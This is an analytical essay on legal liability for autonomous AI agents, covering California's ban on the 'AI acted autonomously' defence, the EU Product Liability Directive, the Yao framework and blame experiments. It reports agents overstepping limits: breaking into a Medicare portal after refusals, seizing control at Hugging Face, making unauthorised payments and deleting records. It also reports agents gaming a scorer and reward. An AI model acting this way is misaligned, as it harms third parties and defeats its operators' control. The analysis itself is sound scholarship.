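### What California forbids a defendant to argue

Since January 1, 2026, a company that loses control of its AI agent cannot defend itself in California by arguing that the agent's own decision, and not the company's carelessness, caused the harm. Under Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

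The section does not affect other defences, so defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of any other person or entity. The California Legislature added amendments in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. Suppose one of the customers whose records the refund agent deleted sues the mail-order company for the refund she never received.

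| The company's argument | Does the section allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to delete the record, so we aren't responsible | No |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the agent would delete records | Yes |
| She wasn't entitled to a refund, so the deletion cost her nothing | Yes |
| The developer supplied the agent with its delete command labelled "archive" | Yes |

The first two arguments can rest on the same facts. To show that the deletion was unforeseeable, the company might present evidence that no similar agent had done such a thing before and that this one had departed from its instructions. A jury would hear much the same evidence under the forbidden defence. But the company would have to show that a careful business could have missed the risk, and the agent's independence alone would not prove that.

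The section also doesn't give anyone a new right to sue, so the customer would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. And since the section concerns claims by plaintiffs, it wouldn't stop a company accused of a crime from telling the jury that its agent had acted alone.

### Defective products

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the agent's intentions matter only as evidence of a defect. In the United States, it is often unclear whether software counts as a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes most of that doubt by expressly covering software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

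Under the revised directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The fact that an agent chose surprising means is therefore a weak defence for its manufacturer.

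The directive also helps claimants when only the developer holds the evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence.

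Someone whose personal agent wiped her family photographs could therefore claim from its developer without showing whether the agent had misunderstood or ignored her. Hugging Face and the mail-order company could not, because only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes. The directive also covers only products on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

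Businesses must instead use contract law or each country's rules on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made claims based on fault easier for them. If a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts would in some circumstances have presumed that this fault caused what the AI system did, unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A business that sues over an agent's conduct may therefore still have to show how somebody's carelessness caused it.

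## How the frameworks handle behaviour that is neither clearly intended nor random

A business that has to prove carelessness may find that the user who gave an agent its task did not fully choose the harmful steps, and that the developer did not specifically foresee them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way for American courts to divide liability in such cases. A court would find where the agent departed from the task someone had authorised and ask who should have prevented that, instead of asking what the agent intended.

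### Plans that stop fitting together

Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes an intention as a commitment within a plan. The intention rules out options that conflict with it and leads to smaller intentions about how to carry it out. Someone who intends to take a train at eight can't rationally also intend to be at a concert across town at that time, and has to work out how to reach the station.

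In Bratman's account, two people act together when their plans fit together. Each intends that they do the activity jointly, and each plan includes the other person's part. They adjust to each other, each continues as long as the other does, and both know all of this.

Yao doesn't think AI agents meet these conditions. Agents imitate them well enough that people delegate work as they would to a competent partner, and Yao uses the conditions to find where the imitation failed. In one example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had authorised the goal, but his plan never included the payment.

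Yao calls this *collaborative planning*, in which the human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. The closest legal comparison is an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Heyneman would therefore not automatically be responsible for the sponsorship. The developer or deployer could be liable for letting the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

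Collaborative planning also covers cases in which the AI gives advice and a human acts on it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Yao would hold the lawyers mainly responsible if the software had labelled the citations as unverified. If it had presented them as real with no sign of uncertainty, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation.

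In *pure tool use*, a person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective or lacks a necessary warning.

In *autonomous drift*, the agent adopts a goal the user never endorsed. Yao's example, drawn from the Character.AI lawsuits, is a companion chatbot that gradually moves, unasked, towards encouraging self-harm. Employers generally stop being liable when an employee abandons his work for a "frolic" of his own, and Yao would likewise release the user from liability. The developer would be strictly liable for a design defect, because it built a system that could abandon the user's plan without checking first.

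These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a victim can sue a contractor, or an employee who acted outside the scope of the job, but can't sue an AI agent. Yao therefore makes the developer liable in the agent's place, which may be good policy but doesn't follow from the older rules.

### Means or a new goal

Yao would have courts classify the particular step that did the harm, not the whole incident, by asking four questions that the agent's log should answer:

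1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affected other people?

An unauthorised step that was connected to the goal is a case of collaborative planning. A step is drift if it had no such connection, or if the agent was pursuing a new final aim that no person had a chance to accept. If the step crossed a high-risk boundary, the agent should have asked first, but the crossing doesn't determine which type of case it is.

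The refund deletion would probably count as collaborative planning on these terms, because deleting the records was a way to empty the queue. The contractor rule would protect the mail-order company as the user. But the company also deployed the agent and let it delete records, so it could still be liable for failing to require confirmation.

Yao describes both the human's state of mind and the model's internals as "dead ends" for a court. But Yao's second question is whether the step was a means to a goal, and Ashton and Ward use much the same relation to define intent. Yao's analysis therefore still includes the agent's purpose, at least as far as it appears in the log. A model's stated subgoals can be misleading, so a court would do better to rely on the model's tool calls and, where possible, on reruns.

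Yao accepts that nobody has compared the framework with court decisions and that users may learn to click through confirmation requests without reading them.

### How people divide the blame

Jurors have their own ideas about who caused a loss. Carro and Lagnado studied these ideas in five online experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then scored each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how able it was to foresee the loss.

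In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking. On average, they scored the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss, and the AI 78 and the user 45 for blame. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What the AI decided | Causing the loss: user / AI | Blame: user / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 |
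| To hack, in order to make money for the user | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 |
| To seek power, and to hack for that purpose | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 |

Participants thought the AI had caused the loss to a much greater extent when it had chosen to hack, but whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. Carro and Lagnado explain this by distinguishing *intention of the action* (acting knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint) from *intention of the outcome* (the results an agent desired or predicted). Participants assigned more of the causation to whichever party had intention of the action.

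The other three experiments recruited 160 people each. One reversed the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack. Participants gave the human about 94 for blame and the AI about 25, so they judged the human more harshly in either role. In another, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause as the AI, and gave the user lower scores than when the story mentioned no developer. The AI's scores hardly changed.

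The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's score for causing the loss fell from 51 to 25, and his score for blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. A defence lawyer might therefore help a user just by describing the software in more detail.

Participants read in the stories what the AI had decided, which real jurors would have to work out from disputed evidence. The results are also of little help in deciding what the law should be. But they suggest that when behaviour is neither clearly intended nor random, jurors may blame the agent most, although none of these legal frameworks would hold it liable.

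### A refusal from a government website

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test.

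Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, deleted anything or kept access.

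Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks "telling the AI agent, 'no'", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". It had documented the breach internally by August 12 but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed an address for security tip-offs from the public. A government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law is adequate, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

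Both this intrusion and the one at Hugging Face were directed at getting information, and OpenAI intended neither. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, whereas the Medicare agent was working on a question about medical spending, which did not suggest breaking into anything. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could also read the agents' transcripts, while the public knows about the Medicare agent mainly from statements by OpenAI and the government.

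### Two intrusions and six frameworks

Most of the frameworks are older than these intrusions. Except for Hilbert's discussion of Hugging Face, the classifications in the table are inferences from each framework's terms, not its proponents' published conclusions.

| Framework | Main question | Evidence needed | Classification of the two cases | Who is responsible | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
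| Only people intend (Ayres and Balkin, Hilbert) | Did the people behind the agent take reasonable care? | Design choices, safeguards, earlier warnings | Both: harm nobody intended, possibly through carelessness | OpenAI, as developer, deployer and user | What the agents were trying to do |
| Intent as a legal tool (Gervais and Nay) | Should the law treat the agent's conduct as intentional? | Instructions, reactions to obstacles, setting | Both: arguably intentional in tort, but not in criminal law | OpenAI | Whether the agents understood what they were doing |
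| Measured intent (Ashton, Cano Córdoba, Ward) | Which results did the behaviour depend on? | Many reruns under changed conditions | Hugging Face: access probably intended as a means. Medicare: likely the same, but untested | No one, since it describes only the agent | Who should pay |
| Records first (Sardianos and colleagues, Gruber and Hilgert) | Which system acted, for whom and in what order? | Reliable logs and delegation records | Hugging Face: initiated by the agents. Medicare: indeterminate without a transcript | The organisation the agents acted for | Purpose |
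| Model forensics | Did the model know that its user or developer would object? | Transcripts, the same model, a copy of the surroundings | Hugging Face: misalignment in some runs, unknown in others. Medicare: unknown | No one, though it shows the developer what to fix | Legal responsibility |
| Collaboration or drift (Yao) | Did the harmful step serve the assigned goal? | A full log of the interaction | Medicare: collaboration by unauthorised means. Hugging Face: collaboration or drift | OpenAI, as developer and deployer | Whether the agents knew they were doing wrong |

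Every framework that holds anyone responsible holds OpenAI responsible, because it built the agents, ran them and gave them their tasks. If a customer had set the tasks, the frameworks would differ much more on who should pay.

Yao's framework does not clearly classify the Hugging Face case because the assigned goal can reasonably be described in two ways. If the goal was to pass the test, finding out how the scorer worked was an unauthorised way of pursuing it. If the goal was to exploit one specified flaw, an agent that tried to disguise an illegitimate answer was pursuing a different goal, which is drift. OpenAI's instructions support the second description because they ruled out every approach except exploiting that flaw.

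The agents may also need different classifications. METR's automated count of motives found opportunistic exploration in 44 of the 100 agents and a wish to help other agents in 21, often alongside an interest in the scorer. An agent that joined mainly to help others would be a clearer case of drift than one that hoped to pass its own test. Yao would make the developer strictly liable for drift, but American product liability law and the European directive generally wouldn't cover the unreleased model behind most of these agents.

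### Grading intent, replacing it or leaving it open

Frameworks based on care don't require a motive, but they depend heavily on what people knew at the time. OpenAI reports that in May agents in training exploited a flaw to reach the internet, and that an internal team saw unauthorised internet access around then. This is some evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the Medicare breach in June. The evidence is much stronger for Hugging Face, because on July 5 staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the company's software store, and the tests resumed two days later.

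OpenAI had a better reason to remove safeguards for the Hugging Face tests, though, because it wanted to measure how well its models could hack. The reason is less clear for an agent researching medical spending on the open internet. In later experiments on the hacking test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make its model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If those precautions worked nearly as well on ordinary research, OpenAI would struggle to defend leaving them out, whether or not the agent had understood the refusal.

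Cano Córdoba's intention quotient grades the agent's behaviour instead. Suppose that OpenAI gave the Medicare task to the same model 100 times and it broke in once, while an agent built to break in would have succeeded 90 times. At the start of the task the quotient would be 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.01. Once the agent had found the flaw and was about to use it, the quotient might be 1. If its scope of agency was 0.9 at the first moment and 1 at the second, the weighted average would be

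(0.9 × 0.01 + 1 × 1) / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.53

That falls between the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, so there would be no verdict. The invented figures describe a model that seldom starts to break in but continues once it has started. Its behaviour at the second moment was certainly directed. The average does not show this because it also includes a moment when almost any other course was more likely.

Gruber and Hilgert use "indeterminate" differently, to describe the evidence rather than the agent. A transcript might resolve the uncertainty by showing that the Medicare agent had misread an error message or had decided to ignore a refusal. But if 0.53 accurately describes how the model behaved, a transcript could not provide a clear answer.

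Investigators can return a finding of "indeterminate", but a court has to decide for one side. If a prosecutor can't prove the required state of mind, the defendant is acquitted. Yao would count missing or selective logs against the party that controlled them, which could reverse the result in a civil case.

### Climbing the fence

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent chose to "scale the fence" when the portal refused it information, Information Age reported. The comparison helps to separate intending an act from intending a wrong. A man who climbs his neighbour's fence to fetch a ball intends to enter the garden, but he may not have seen the keep-out sign and probably doesn't want to damage anything. Under ordinary tort law he has trespassed because he meant to enter, even if he wrongly believed the garden was his own. Burglary generally requires that he entered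 a building intending to commit a crime inside.

The agents at Hugging Face intended to gain access, at least in the sense that matters for trespass. They searched for credentials, changed methods when something failed, and shared what worked. There is much less evidence that they intended damage. On Bratman's account, an agent that intended damage would have looked for ways to cause it and treated an opportunity to do so as progress. Yet one agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines decided against it. The Medicare agent also seems to have deleted nothing.

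Knowing that access is forbidden is different from either intention. Under the Model Penal Code, a person acts purposely towards a circumstance, such as a lack of permission, if he is aware of it. A human who deliberately entered a computer system, knowing that he had no permission, could meet that standard even if he would have been just as happy to have permission. Some Hugging Face agents had the same combination of knowledge and deliberate action, because they wrote that the attack was outside their authority and then took part.

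Ward's test would not show that an agent intended to enter without permission if it would have entered just as readily with permission, because the lack of permission was then not one of its reasons for acting. A court considering whether the agent knew it lacked permission would need evidence of what the agent had noticed.

That evidence is missing in the Medicare case. Albanese described the blocks as a clear "no", but he didn't say what message the agent received. A message that the data was confidential would be good evidence that the agent knew it was off limits. A general server error would not be, because agents are supposed to work around ordinary faults. The refund agent's fraud hold raises the same difficulty.

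Even a clear message would not settle whether an AI agent can be guilty. Mukherjee and Chang accept that an AI system can perform a prohibited act, such as accessing a protected computer, but deny that it can have the guilty mind that a crime requires. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a weaker sense of words like "want", meaning only that an agent behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular result. In this sense, the Medicare agent was trying to get in, and investigators need no stronger sense to look for the cause. But this sense is much too weak to justify blaming the agent, since it also applies to a navigation system.

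### Where they combine and where they conflict

Many of the answers in the table are compatible, because the frameworks were designed to answer different questions. Investigators of the Medicare breach could first use logs from OpenAI and the portal to establish the agent's instructions and what each refusal contained. They could then run the same model many times on a copy of the portal. In some runs the portal would return a notice that the data was confidential, in others it would return an ordinary error, and in others the agent would already have the figures it needed.

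If the agent broke in only after an error, it was probably mistaken about whether it had permission. If it also broke in after a clear refusal, it more likely knew it didn't have permission. If it stopped when it had the figures, the break-in was a means to the assigned research, which is what Yao needs to know. Hilbert could use the same results to decide how to divide responsibility between training and deployment.

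METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions, according to The Decoder. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI describes a training example in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, although its tools offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Working around a missing function is much like working around a refusal, so such training is one place to look, but no published evidence connects that training run to the Medicare agent.

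Other differences would force a court to choose between two conflicting rules. If an economist at a university had given the Medicare agent its task, Yao would treat the agent as an independent contractor, so the university would generally not be liable for the agent's methods unless it had approved or controlled them. Ayres and Balkin would compare the agent with an employee, so the university would be liable for what the agent did if it would be liable for a research assistant who broke into a website to get the figures.

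The employee comparison seems to fit an organisation that writes the agent's standing instructions, chooses its tools and can stop it at any time. The contractor comparison suits an individual who buys a finished service and sees only the result. Heyneman is closer to the individual, and the mail-order company to an employer.

The frameworks also conflict over missing evidence. Yao's rule on lost logs is compatible with a finding of "indeterminate", because a court could make a company pay for its poor records while admitting that nobody knows why the agent acted. Gervais and Nay go further by letting opacity count towards treating the conduct as intentional. A court that did this would be replacing "indeterminate" with a finding of intent, which Gruber and Hilgert's classification is meant to prevent.

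Stricter duties on people would avoid some of these disputes. Krook discusses requiring developers to ensure that their agents follow the law, making deployers strictly liable when agents don't, and forbidding users to use illegal agents. Under such rules, the victim would not have to prove that anyone at the company had been careless or intended the harm. But someone would still have to decide whether the agent had broken the law. Hacking offences generally require intentional access, so a court might have to decide what the agent intended before holding the deployer strictly liable. Legislators could avoid this by defining the agent's duty by its conduct alone, for example by prohibiting any unauthorised entry into a system, whatever the agent believed.
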